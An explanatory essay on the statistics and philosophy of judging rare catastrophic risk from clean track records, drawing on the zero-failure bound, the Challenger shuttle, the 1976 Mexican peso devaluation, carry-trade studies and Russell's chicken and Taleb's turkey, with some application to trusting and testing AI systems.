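# Why a clean track record cannot reveal rare catastrophic risk

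## What a clean record can and cannot measure

A track record is a series of past results that people use as evidence about future ones. Banks lend on credit histories, and hospitals hire surgeons on past outcomes. The method works well for common events but badly for a tail risk, which is a small chance of a very large loss, because a run of results can easily be too short to contain such a loss. A clean record is one with no instance of the failure in question, and elementary probability sets quite exact limits on what it can support.

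This question is now a practical one for artificial intelligence. Suppose an AI system has chosen research projects for several years without explaining its choices, and they have turned out well. Should its owners now trust it with a choice that could go irreversibly wrong? *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) already lists setting research priorities among the high-stakes decisions in which developers should track the use of AI. Good records do lead to trust, and often they should. In the experiments behind *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), the more capable AI models checked a teammate roughly 60 to 85% less once it had proved reliable. Models that kept checking everything were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust.

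The value of a clean record depends on exposure, the number of occasions (such as days, miles, queries or choices) on which the failure could have happened. A pilot who has made 1,000 flights, five of them through ice, has an exposure of five to accidents that only ice can cause. It also matters whether the failure is an irreversible error, a mistake whose harm nobody can undo. People can learn from an ordinary mistake and correct it on the next attempt, but the first informative result of an irreversible error may be the catastrophe itself.

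### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, and that the trials do not influence one another. One trial goes well with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a long clean run very unlikely, so anyone who sees such a run can reject large values of p. By the usual convention, statisticians reject every p that would have produced the clean run less than 5% of the time. The borderline value solves

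(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

The zero-failure bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at a stated confidence. At 95% confidence, it is about 3 divided by the exposure, an approximation known as the rule of three. The exact figure is 2.95% for 100 clean trials and 0.30% for 1,000. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit the rule to a 1981 paper by Louis and a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to doctors at a time when surgeons were claiming series of operations with no deaths or no complications. At 95% confidence, fifty operations without a complication rule out only complication rates above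 about 6%.

The bound means that if p were above 3/n, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5%. It is not an estimate of p, and it does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 3/n. A system exactly at the bound has a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next run of the same length.

The American Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger accident in January 1986. At 95% confidence, 24 clean flights rule out only failure rates above 11.7%, or about one flight in eight and a half. According to the physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, NASA's managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000 and its working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. Decades later, NASA's safety office calculated that the chance of disaster had been 1 in 9 on each of the first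 nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, including Challenger's last, the space news site collectSPACE reported. At those odds, the chance of 24 clean flights in a row was about 7%.

Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the shuttle's risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The risk fell substantially only after accidents had exposed them. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights. These near misses, which came close to catastrophic failure, were warnings, but officials took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the erosion was tolerable. Feynman compared this to drawing comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

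### Probability and size

Whether a bound of 0.3% is reassuring depends on how large the loss would be, because expected loss is the probability of a failure multiplied by the size of the loss. A clean record bounds the probability but contains no information about the size.

Suppose a system usually gains one unit of money per choice and has made 1,000 choices without a failure. If the feared failure would cost 100 units, the expected loss at the upper bound on p, the probability of failure per choice, is 0.3 units per choice, and the system is still worth using. If the failure would cost 100,000 units, the same record gives an expected loss at the bound of 300 units per choice, far more than the gain. The system is worth using only if p is smaller than the gain divided by the loss. Establishing this from a clean record alone requires a number of clean choices equal to about three times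 the loss divided by the gain. That is 300,000 choices in the second case, and the standards for flight software and self-driving cars require far more.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, calculates expected loss by multiplying the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure gets past the safeguards and does harm, and the average severity of the harm. Each factor needs its own evidence. Counting failures in normal operation helps estimate how often the system fails, but only tests that start from a failure show what the safeguards catch, and estimating severity requires studying the consequences. Evidence about severity is scarce in AI testing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 standard test sets and found only 36 that distinguish between levels of harm.

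Expected loss, if anything, understates how serious irreversible errors are. An insurer that covers thousands of houses pays out close to the expected loss each year. Someone who faces one irreversible error has no other outcomes to average it against and cannot make up for it with later gains. Srivastava therefore classes every irreversible harm as high-consequence, whatever safeguards are in place, and applies stricter rules to it.

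### Two hypotheses and a prior

The zero-failure bound leaves out everything that the observer knew before the record began. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts that knowledge back in. Suppose there are only two possibilities. Either the system is safe and never fails in the way people fear, or it is dangerous and does so with probability p on each trial. A safe system is certain to produce a clean record, and a dangerous one produces it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Bayes' rule then gives

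odds of danger after the record = odds of danger before it × (1 − p)ⁿ.

For small p the multiplier is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, so it depends on p times n, the average number of failures a dangerous system would have shown. A clean record nearly rules out a dangerous system when that number is 5 or 10, but when it is 0.01 the multiplier is 0.99 and the odds barely change. The table shows the results for an observer who starts with a 10% belief that the system is dangerous and then sees 1,000 clean trials.

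| Failure rate if dangerous | Chance that a dangerous system stays clean | Belief in danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 9.9% |

For failures of 1 in 10,000 or rarer, 1,000 successes leave the observer's estimate roughly unchanged. Someone who had started at 50% would also stay close to 50%, so the two can see the same record and still disagree without either making a mistake in reasoning.

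Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this update to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful answers. The hypotheses are less extreme, namely that the harm rate is either p or half of p. If p is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the safer hypothesis by a factor of nearly 14. If p is 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3, and at 0.001% it is practically 1. Kaur also makes the required evidence depend on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the odds start even, the record has to shift them by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean prompts if p is 1% and 92,097 if p is 0.01%.

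A well-founded prior can lower the upper limit on a risk considerably. Winkler and colleagues use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which a new contrast agent for radiology has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent caused about 15 per 10,000. The zero-failure bound is 1.8%. An observer who expects the new agent to resemble the old one gets a 95% upper limit of 0.11% from the same 167 patients, about 16 times lower. But this improvement comes from long experience with a similar substance. A system without a close predecessor may have no comparable figure, and the conclusion then depends mostly on the choice of prior.

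### The assumptions behind the reading

These calculations assume that trials are independent, conditions are stable and somebody would have noticed any failure. A clean record alone does not confirm any of these assumptions.

Trials are independent when, for a given failure rate, the result of one does not change the probability that the next will fail. Near-duplicate test prompts are not independent. Under the standard correction that Kaur uses, if prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 inside each family, the test provides only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider the extreme case, where a system that passes its first test passes every later one. If its failure rate is p, its chance of a clean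 record is 1 − p however long the test lasts, so software with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

They also modelled an assessor who sees a 5% chance that results cluster in this direction and who interprets that doubt as pessimistically as possible. As clean tests accumulate, this assessor's confidence rises to a peak, then falls towards zero, because an endless clean run starts to suggest bad testing. This is a worst case, and small doubts make little difference early on. Still, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) think there are often good reasons to expect software failures to be correlated, and they cite results where small departures from independence matter considerably.

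Conditions are stable when the failure rate in future use equals the rate during the record. Kaur notes that without some such link, a clean test places no upper limit on failures in use, because every failure might occur in situations the test never sampled. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, call their version of the link the transport assumption and state that the audit does not test it. They also show that how much a record can support depends heavily on the rules of later use. Suppose an AI agent has failed ten times out of ten at each of the four steps of a dangerous task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record can support a limit of 1% on its chance of completing the task for up to 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports the same limit for only 10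 attempts.

Salako and Zhao point out that unreliable software may appear perfect because its failures went undetected or its tests were easier than real use. A record that ends too soon also misses harm that takes years to show. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) bound the chance that an AI system's next session brings a kind of failure not yet seen. In its basic form, their guarantee requires independent tasks, a fixed pattern of use and a reliable procedure for recognising failures. They can relax the last two conditions, but only if testers know how the pattern of use differs and still check some of the failure labels.

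### Average skill and frequent failures

Where the assumptions hold, a track record can measure how often a system succeeds, even if nobody understands how it makes its choices. If 600 of 1,000 projects succeeded, the underlying success rate is probably within about three percentage points of 60%. A clean record also rules out frequent failures. By Kaur's figures, a system that fails once in 100 trials has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. For a system that fails once in 1,000, 2,995 trials are enough to keep that chance below 5%. Where failures are common, a clean record can even be stronger evidence than an observed failure. At a harm rate of 1%, 520 prompts without harm provide 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm.

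The record's average, however, covers only the results that happened. Suppose again that each choice gains one unit, and that one choice in 10,000 loses 100,000 units. The true average is a loss of about nine units per choice, but about nine times out of ten, a record of 1,000 choices will show a gain of one unit on every choice.

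## The Mexican peso before the 1976 devaluation

In the 1970s, economists encountered a risk in the market for Mexican pesos that did not appear in the past record. From April 1954 to August 1976, the Mexican authorities held the peso at 0.08 US dollars, or 12.50 pesos to the dollar. Córdoba and Ortiz (1979) point out in *Aspectos deflacionarios de la devaluación del peso mexicano de 1976* that this parity lasted 22 years without interruption. Anyone who judged the peso by its past exchange rate would have seen no risk in it.

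Traders in Chicago nevertheless priced the peso as if it might fall. They dealt in futures, which are contracts to exchange a currency on a later date at a price fixed today. Year-ahead contracts for June 1975 sold at 2.6% below the official rate, and those for June 1976 at 2.7% below. Both times the peso was still worth 0.08 dollars on the delivery date, so the buyers made a small profit. In August 1976 the authorities gave up the fixed rate, and the peso fell to about 0.05 dollars. Someone who had agreed to pay 0.0779 dollars for each peso lost about 36% of that price, which was more than 13 years' worth of the earlier profits.

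The peso lost about 37% of its dollar value. Accounts of the devaluation usually put the fall at 46%, which is the logarithmic change, or the difference between the natural logarithms of the peso's dollar price before and after.

The origin of the term "peso problem" is uncertain, though economists often attribute it to Milton Friedman. Kenneth Rogoff worked on the problem in a 1977 manuscript and a 1980 dissertation at MIT, and William Krasker used the phrase in the title of a 1980 journal article. Krasker's article examined the exchange rate between the mark and the pound during the German hyperinflation, according to *Carry Trade and Currency Crash Risk* (Mavuş Kütük and van Wijnbergen, 2025).

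A peso problem is a bias in a sample of past data caused by the absence of a rare event that people rightly expected. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) explains that a market working properly can look flawed because its prices allow for an extreme possibility.

### Why correct forecasts looked wrong

Lizondo (1983), in *Foreign exchange futures prices under fixed exchange rates*, treated the expected price of the peso as an average of two outcomes:

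E[S] = (1 − p)S₀ + pS₁.

Here S₀ is the fixed rate, S₁ is the price after a devaluation, and p is the probability of a devaluation before the contract falls due. Suppose that traders know p and S₁ exactly and set the futures price F equal to E[S]. If the fixed rate holds, the peso turns out to be worth more than they forecast, and their error is

S₀ − F = p(S₀ − S₁).

If the fixed rate breaks, the peso is worth less than they forecast, and the error is

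S₁ − F = −(1 − p)(S₀ − S₁).

Multiplied by their probabilities, the two errors both have size p(1 − p)(S₀ − S₁) but opposite signs, so they cancel and the forecast is right on average. The table shows this for a futures price 2.6% below the fixed rate and a devaluation to 0.05 dollars.

| Outcome after a year | Probability | Price of a peso | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate holds | 93.1% | $0.0800 | +$0.0021 |
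| Devaluation | 6.9% | $0.0500 | −$0.0279 |

Nobody observes the average, though. In every year without a devaluation, the traders' forecast is too low by about the same amount. Under the usual tests, competent traders' errors should be unpredictable and average zero, so a statistician who has only those years will conclude that the traders are incompetent, and each further clean year will strengthen that conclusion. Krasker showed that the possibility of a crash invalidates such tests. Blanco (1986), in *The Term Structure of the Futures Exchange Rates for a Fixed Exchange Rate System*, draws on Krasker for the pattern that reveals the problem: under a fixed rate, forecast errors keep one sign while the rate holds and take the other when it breaks.

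### The probability behind the discount

Solving Lizondo's formula for p gives

p = (S₀ − F) / (S₀ − S₁),

which is the futures discount divided by the size of the fall. With the logarithmic figure for the fall, that is 2.6/46, or about 5.7% a year. With plain dollar prices it is the 6.9% in the table.

A risk of this size is compatible with a long clean record. At 5.7% a year, the chance of a decade without a devaluation is (1 − 0.057)¹⁰, or 56%, and at 6.9% it is 49%. If the risk had been the same throughout, the chance of no devaluation in the full 22 years would have been 28% or 21%. By the zero-failure bound, 22 clean years rule out, at 95% confidence, only devaluation rates above 12.7% a year, about twice the rate that the futures prices imply.

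The implied probability of 5.7% is rather uncertain. It is based on the size of the fall that actually happened, which traders in 1974 could not have known. The discount gives only the probability of a fall multiplied by its size, so if traders had feared a fall of just 20%, the same discount would imply a probability of 13%. The calculation also ignores risk premiums, the extra reward that people demand for bearing a risk. If part of the discount was a risk premium, traders thought the probability was lower than 5.7%.

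### The market and the analyst

In the spring of 1976, traders would not pay the full 0.08 dollars per peso for peso futures, even though buying them had made between 2 and 3% a year, with no losses and almost no variation. An analyst who had only those returns would conclude that the sellers had been foolish and that the contract was a bargain, but the traders had seen the same exchange rates.

People watching the peso could know more than the analyst because the mechanism behind a fixed exchange rate is observable. A central bank holds its currency at a fixed price by selling dollars, which it can do only while its reserves last. In Blanco's model, the central bank's domestic lending drains the reserves, and the bank devalues when they fall to a critical level. Blanco fitted the model to peso futures from 1973 to 1981. For the second quarter of 1976, it gives a 37.5% chance of devaluation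 in the next quarter, when the devaluation did occur, and a 65.5% chance within three quarters.

Blanco reconstructed those figures years later from data that included the devaluation, so they are less impressive than they look. Blanco also changed the model's equation for prices to make the probabilities peak before devaluations rather than during them, as they had in an earlier version built with Peter Garber. However, the Handbook of Exchange Rates' *Empirical Work* finds that the earlier version's probabilities clearly rose as a crisis approached.

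The futures discounts are better evidence, since traders had staked money on them before the event. The peso contract was among the most active in the world in 1973 and again in 1975 and 1976, according to the thesis *Eficiencia en futuros y opciones*, so the discounts did not come from a handful of eccentric trades. Such a market price can therefore be evidence of a risk that does not appear in the track record. It is only as reliable as the traders' knowledge, but they have a financial reason to inform themselves.

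### Unseen disasters in other markets

Economists soon applied the same reasoning to the much larger stock market. Over long periods shares have returned far more than safe government bills, and it is hard to explain with standard economic models why investors should need so large a reward. Thomas Rietz suggested in 1988 that investors were allowing for a small chance of economic collapse. If the collapse does not come during the years that economists study, shares look too cheap, just as peso futures did. Robert Barro took up the idea in 2006 and looked for disasters in the twentieth-century history of many economies. Studying many countries can help when one country's record is short and clean, because a disaster missing from its data may be present in another's, provided that the countries are similar enough to compare.

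Barro and three co-authors later estimated the probability of such a disaster at 1.4% a year. At that rate, a country would have about an even chance of going 50 years without one.

Economists applied the idea to the currency carry trade, in which an investor borrows in a currency with a low interest rate and lends in one with a high rate. The investor earns the difference unless the high-rate currency falls. Buying peso futures at a discount was essentially the same bet, and some investment funds have built strategies around earning such premiums. In theory, the high-rate currency should fall enough, on average, to cancel the gain, but in practice it has not.

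*Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* (Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues, 2008, revised until 2010) measured the carry trade's returns across 20 currencies from February 1976 to July 2009. A portfolio split equally among the available trades earned 4.8% a year. American shares earned 5.8% a year more than Treasury bills, but with about three times the volatility. The carry trade's worst monthly loss was 8.9%, compared with 23% for shares. During the financial crisis, the carry trade lost 10.7% from peak to trough, while shares lost more than half their value.

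Ordinary measures of risk did not explain the gains, which were unrelated to consumption growth, industrial production or the stock market. A widely used model of share returns predicted a gain of 0.15% a year, but the actual gain was 4.8%. A peso problem was the obvious possible explanation.

### Can anyone test for an event that did not happen?

The problem with this explanation is that it can fit any average return on an investment. Someone can name a disaster, choose a size and probability to match, and call the return fair compensation for the risk. Because the disaster did not occur, no past return can contradict the explanation. Burnside and colleagues concede that their own method can always produce values that fit the observed gains.

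They answered this by looking at the price of insurance. A currency option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a currency at a set price. An investor who lends in a high-interest currency can buy the right to sell it at close to today's rate, so that a crash costs little more than the price of the option. If the carry trade's profit is a reward for crash risk, paying someone else to take that risk should use up the profit. If crash risk has little to do with the profit, the insurance should be cheap and most of the profit should remain.

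Between February 1987 and April 2009, the uninsured trade in six currencies against the dollar earned 3.0% a year and the insured trade earned 1.6%. The difference between these averages is not statistically significant, so Burnside and colleagues rely on a further test. The insured trade's gains moved with the stock market, and once they adjusted for that ordinary risk, the remaining gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same adjustment had left almost all of the uninsured trade's gain unexplained. They concluded that the uninsured gain was a reward for bearing the risk of an event that never occurred in their sample.

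They could also estimate how bad that event would be. In a crash, an insured investor loses the cost of the insurance, about 1% in the month. The uninsured trade earned roughly twice as much as the insured one in normal months. If both gains are fair rewards for the risk of the same event, the uninsured trade must lose roughly twice as much when it happens, or about 2%.

A 2% loss is much smaller than the losses in the worst months on record. With a disaster probability of 1.4% a year, it could explain the observed profit only if investors valued a dollar during the event about 106 times as highly as a dollar in normal times. This is the main result in the version that Burnside and colleagues published in 2011. The event investors fear would be a general economic disaster, in which even a small loss hurts badly, and the currencies themselves need not collapse.

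A multiplier of 106 may just restate the original puzzle, so Burnside and colleagues repeated the exercise with American shares, comparing a plain investment in the stock market with one insured by options. They estimated that shares would lose about 19% in the disaster month and that the multiplier was 82, which is not statistically different from 106. This gives the explanation some support, because one invented to fit the first market would not necessarily fit the second. But the first multiplier has a standard error of 38, so a fairly wide range of results for shares would also have been statistically consistent with it.

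### Disagreement over the option test

Jurek (2013), in *Crash-Neutral Currency Carry Trades*, ran a similar test and reached the opposite conclusion. Jurek bought options that pay out only after a large fall, whereas Burnside and colleagues had bought options that pay out after almost any fall. Jurek's options are cheaper but leave the investor exposed to everyday movements. Jurek also insured each of the 45 pairs among ten major currencies directly. Earlier work had insured both sides of a trade against the dollar, which means paying for protection against dollar movements that may not affect the trade.

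From 1999 to 2012, Jurek's insured trades remained clearly profitable. Crash risk accounted for less than 10% of the uninsured return in the basic estimates, and 20 to 30% after a cautious allowance for the cost of trading options. The volatility implied by option prices would have had to be about 40% higher to eliminate the insured profit.

Jurek's choice of options seems more relevant to the question, because a peso problem concerns large falls. But an investor who renews these options every month at the new, lower exchange rate limits each month's loss, not the total. The carry trade in Jurek's data lost 35% in 2008 through a series of bad months, without a single crash.

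The test also works only if the insurance was fairly priced. Caballero and Doyle argue in *Carry Trade and Systemic Risk* (2012) that it was underpriced. They found that carry trades insured with currency options made large returns because the options were cheap protection against trouble in the whole financial system. They also count Burnside and colleagues' result as evidence against crash risk, since insurance left the returns roughly unchanged. They can read it that way because the gap between 3.0% and 1.6% is too uncertain to settle the question by itself.

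Jurek checked whether the options were too cheap by comparing the volatility implied by their prices with the volatility that followed. Implied volatility was higher for most currency pairs, which suggests that the options were not too cheap. But this check depends on the same historical record. If a crash was missing from those years, the volatility that followed was lower than investors should have expected, and the options could look expensive while still being too cheap for the true risk.

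Other researchers have found a larger role for crashes. *Crash Risk in Currency Markets* (Farhi, Fraiberger and colleagues, 2009) presents a model of option prices that economists can estimate even from years without a disaster. According to Jurek, a later version attributes 46% of carry trade returns to disaster risk. Jurek thinks this is too high, partly because the model treats every sudden jump in a currency as a worldwide event and so counts local shocks as disasters.

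The newest test, by Mavuş Kütük and van Wijnbergen, uses the Turkish lira from 2006 to 2019. An investor who borrowed dollars and lent lira for a month at a time earned an average of 1.78% a year uninsured and 0.67% insured, so insurance reduced the return by 62%. For three-month and six-month trades, the reductions were 46% and 77%. Like Burnside and colleagues, they used options that pay out after almost any fall, and they suggest that this may explain the difference from Jurek, along with the choice of currency. The lira is riskier than the currencies in Jurek's sample. The percentages are also imprecise, because the average uninsured one-month return of 1.78% is very small relative to its standard deviation of 53 percentage points at an annual rate.

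On balance, these tests answer the criticism that peso explanations are untestable. Option prices can show that a supposed disaster accounts for too little of a return, and Jurek's results seriously challenge the peso explanation for major currencies. But the tests have not produced an agreed figure, and estimates range from less than 10% to 77%.

### Risks that traders do not see

Futures and options prices can reveal a hidden risk only if traders have noticed it. Traders seem to have largely missed a later Mexican devaluation, in late 1994, when the peso lost about 36% of its dollar value, nearly the same proportion as in 1976. In *An Empirical Devaluation Model of the Mexican Peso*, an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, Eng (2003) applied Blanco and Garber's model to the years before the 1994 crisis. The estimated probability of devaluation fell through most of that period and was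 only 17% just before the crisis.

Market prices were no better at predicting the devaluation. Mexico had issued some government debt in pesos and some linked to the dollar. Investors who feared a devaluation would have demanded a higher interest rate on the peso debt, but the gap between the two rates stayed small until the devaluation. Eng thinks the causes lay largely outside the economic quantities in the model, and points to the assassination of the ruling party's presidential candidate and a sharp rise in American interest rates. No futures discount was available this time because trading in peso futures had lapsed in the mid-1980s.

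## Russell's chicken and Taleb's turkey

The peso traders of 1976 could examine the reserves that supported the exchange rate as well as its clean record. Philosophers have long studied the harder case, in which an observer has only the record. Their best-known example is a bird that a farmer feeds every day until he kills it.

The example illustrates a problem that the Scottish philosopher David Hume posed in the eighteenth century. People expect the future to resemble the past, but it is hard to justify this expectation. Logic alone does not justify it, because we can suppose without contradiction that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1912) explained in *The Problems of Philosophy* why experience does not justify it either. We have experience of past futures but not of future futures, so arguing that the future will resemble the past because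 it always has assumes the point in dispute.

Russell's chicken appears in the chapter *On Induction*, among examples of animals that form expectations by habit. The man who has fed the chicken every day of its life finally wrings its neck. Russell concludes that repetition can make the next case more and more probable, but never certain. Experience can neither prove nor disprove this principle, so people must either accept it without such proof or give up all their expectations, including that bread will nourish them.

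In *The Black Swan*, Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2007) replaced the chicken with a turkey that is fed for 1,000 days before being killed for Thanksgiving. He focuses on how much the bird stands to lose. In the prologue, he defines a Black Swan as an event that nothing in the past convincingly points to, that has an extreme impact, and that people explain afterwards as if it had been predictable. One of his human examples is Edward Smith, who reportedly said in 1907 that he had never been in an accident worth speaking of, and who was captain of the *Titanic* when it sank five years later.

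### The bird's confidence

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a formula for this kind of prediction, known as the rule of succession. Let θ be the unknown chance that the farmer feeds the bird on any given day, and suppose that at first every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of n feedings in a row is then the average of θⁿ over all those values, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + 1 feedings in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of one more feeding after n:

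(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After one feeding, the bird should be 67% confident that it will be fed again. That rises to 92% after ten feedings and 99.9% (1,001/1,002) after 1,000. Because each feeding raises the bird's confidence, it is most confident on the last day of its life.

The same method gives much less support to longer forecasts. After n feedings, the chance of m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 feedings, that is 50% for the next 1,000 days and 17% for the next 5,000. Taleb imagines an observer who projects the pattern over periods this long, well beyond what the rule supports. The chance approaches zero as m grows, so on Laplace's assumptions no number of past feedings makes it at all probable that they will continue forever. Russell thought that enough repetitions could make even a general law nearly certain, but that requires assuming instead that the law has some probability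 before the first observation.

### One cause for the feedings and the slaughter

Laplace's rule treats the days as repeated trials with one stable chance of success. That assumption fails here because the farmer feeds the turkey to fatten it and kills it once it is fat. The feedings and the slaughter therefore have the same cause, and each feeding brings the slaughter closer.

Suppose the bird knew that the farmer had chosen the day of slaughter in advance, with each of 1,250 days equally likely. After n feedings, 1,250 − n days remain, so the chance that the next day is fatal is 1/(1,250 − n). The table compares this chance with the risk that Laplace's rule gives.

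| Feedings so far | Risk of death next day, Laplace's rule | Risk of death next day, slaughter within 1,250 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.08% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.40% |
| 1,200 | 0.08% | 2.0% |
| 1,249 | 0.08% | 100% |

The two estimates cross after 624 feedings. From then on, a bird that relies on Laplace's rule is too confident, and its error grows every day. The turkey feels safest when the danger is greatest, which is why Taleb suggests that its experience may have a negative value.

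A clean record does not always hide a growing danger. A thousand safe operations by a surgeon, for example, do not make the next one more dangerous. In other cases, danger builds up while the successes continue, as it did in Mexico when the central bank's reserves were draining away behind a fixed exchange rate. It can also build up because people respond to success by taking larger risks. Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, written during the financial crisis, gives the example of the economist Ben Bernanke, who spoke in 2004 of a new moderation in economic life while, in Taleb's view, the financial system was becoming steadily riskier.

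### Four random processes

A record can mislead even when the underlying chances never change. In *On the Unfortunate Problem of the Nonobservability of the Probability Distribution*, Taleb and Pilpel (2004) imagine an observer who must estimate the average of a hidden random process, which they call a generator, from its results. They compare four generators.

The easiest distribution to learn from a sample is a bounded one, such as the throws of a die. The average must lie between 1 and 6, and no single throw can move the average of a large sample far. Even under Taleb and Pilpel's deliberately loose assumption about how widely the throws vary, the average of 100 throws has a standard error of at most 0.5. A real die has no rare, extreme face. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of landing on 1,000,000, its average would be almost one point higher, and most samples would not reveal the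 difference.

The normal distribution, or bell curve, has no upper or lower limit, yet a sample from it is nearly as informative as one from a distribution that does. As values get more extreme, their probability falls much faster than their size grows. Among results more than two standard deviations above the average, 94% are less than three above it. An observer can therefore miss the most extreme results and still estimate the average well.

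Their next generator usually follows a bell curve but occasionally jumps to a result from a second, far more extreme one. Suppose that ordinary days bring a gain of one unit on average, with a standard deviation of one unit, and that one day in 1,000 brings a large loss instead. About 37% of samples of 1,000 days will contain no jump at all. In those samples the observer will measure an average of about 1 and a standard deviation of about 1, whatever the size of the loss. The true values can be very different:

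| Loss on a jump day | True average per day | True standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.9 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 32 |
| 10,000 | −9 | 316 |
| 1,000,000 | −999 | 31,607 |

The observer can still put an upper limit on the probability of a jump, as Taleb and Pilpel do with a version of the zero-failure bound. But the observer has no results from the second curve and therefore knows nothing about its average. A small probability multiplied by an unlimited loss can still be any number, so Taleb and Pilpel conclude that the observer should not estimate the overall average.

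Their last generator uses Lévy-stable distributions with an exponent of 1 or less, whose tails are so heavy that they have no average. At an exponent of exactly 1, the average of a million results is as erratic as a single result, so collecting more data does not help. They treat a process that keeps changing unpredictably as equivalent to this one. The comparison is loose, because a changing process may have an ordinary average at every moment, but in both cases the average of past results is a poor guide to the next result.

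Financial data can closely resemble the jump case. Taleb describes a portfolio of contracts linked to British interest rates from 1988 to 2008, in which a single day accounted for close to 99% of the variation over 20 years. On that day the European Monetary System, which limited movements between European currencies, broke down. Anyone who measured the portfolio's risk without that day would have missed nearly all of it.

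Jumps matter even to an observer who is not sure they exist. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that a process follows a bell curve, but allows a 0.1% chance that it is a jump process with one huge loss every 1,000 days. Under the bell curve, the chance of a loss ten standard deviations below the average is less than 1 in 10²². Allowing for the jump process raises that chance to about 1 in a million, and 1,000 clean days reduce it only to about 1 in 2.7 million. Taleb and Pilpel therefore reject the usual remedy of a safety margin. A trader who can tolerate a one-in-a-million risk of bankruptcy may accept only trades with a calculated risk of one in a trillion, but that margin is worthless if the calculation assumed the wrong process.

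Their advice to give no estimate at all is harder to accept. They reach it by allowing jumps of any size and assuming that the observer knows only the past results. An outside limit on the loss, such as a cap in a contract, also limits the expected loss. In his later essay, Taleb similarly recommends changing what is at stake so that extreme events can do only limited harm.

### Does the argument prove too much?

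People trust bridges and medicines partly because they have worked before. If the turkey's death is a reason to disregard past success, it also seems to be a reason to stop using bridges and medicines.

Hume's problem alone cannot justify this selective distrust, because it applies equally to every record and so gives no reason to doubt an exchange rate more than a bridge. A consistent sceptic could not even call a disaster likely, since that is also a belief about the future. Taleb does not defend this scepticism. In *The Black Swan*, he tells people who ask how someone so conscious of risk ever crosses the street that he advises only against crossing it blindfolded.

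Unlike the turkey, which didn't know why it was fed, engineers understand how a bridge works. Taleb and Pilpel point out that a million coin tosses do not rule out the coin exploding like a nuclear bomb on the next toss, though physics does. They argue that physical systems are generally bounded because their energy is limited, whereas many financial losses have no comparable limit. Engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear from the strength of its steel, without counting safe crossings. A long history of safe use is much less reassuring when each use brings failure closer, as each feeding brought the turkey closer to slaughter. If a steel bridge has a fatigue crack, each heavy lorry lengthens the crack, so engineers have to inspect the steel.

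Doctors often know less about how a drug works than engineers know about a bridge, but one patient's bad reaction does not usually cause another's. The harm comes case by case, and doctors can stop prescribing the drug after the first few cases. A clean trial may miss a rare side effect, but that error does not expose everyone to irreversible harm at once.

Knowledge of mechanisms also comes from experience, so it does not solve Hume's problem. But it lets people combine evidence from many records. Russell observed that the laws of motion are better supported than the sunrise because the sunrise is only one of countless cases that confirm them. A turkey that knew what had happened to earlier flocks would not have judged its future by its own 1,000 days. Laplace similarly noted that someone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident that it will rise again than his rule,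 which only counts past sunrises, would justify.

The turkey's death did not surprise the butcher, and Taleb accepts that a Black Swan exists only relative to what somebody knows. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were one for the victims but not for the perpetrators. The story is therefore largely about the bird's ignorance and has little to do with induction, as Russell's discussion of swans helps explain. Probability is relative to the available data. Someone who has seen only white swans can reason soundly that all swans are probably white, even though some are black, but should be less confident if they also know that colour varies widely within animal species. The turkey, likewise, may have reasoned well from very poor data.

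A clean record is weak evidence about a rare disaster when the observer does not know what produces the results, and a longer record of the same kind may not supply that knowledge. This is a narrower claim than saying that the past is no guide to the future. For some risks, nobody understands the mechanism the way the butcher does in Taleb's story.

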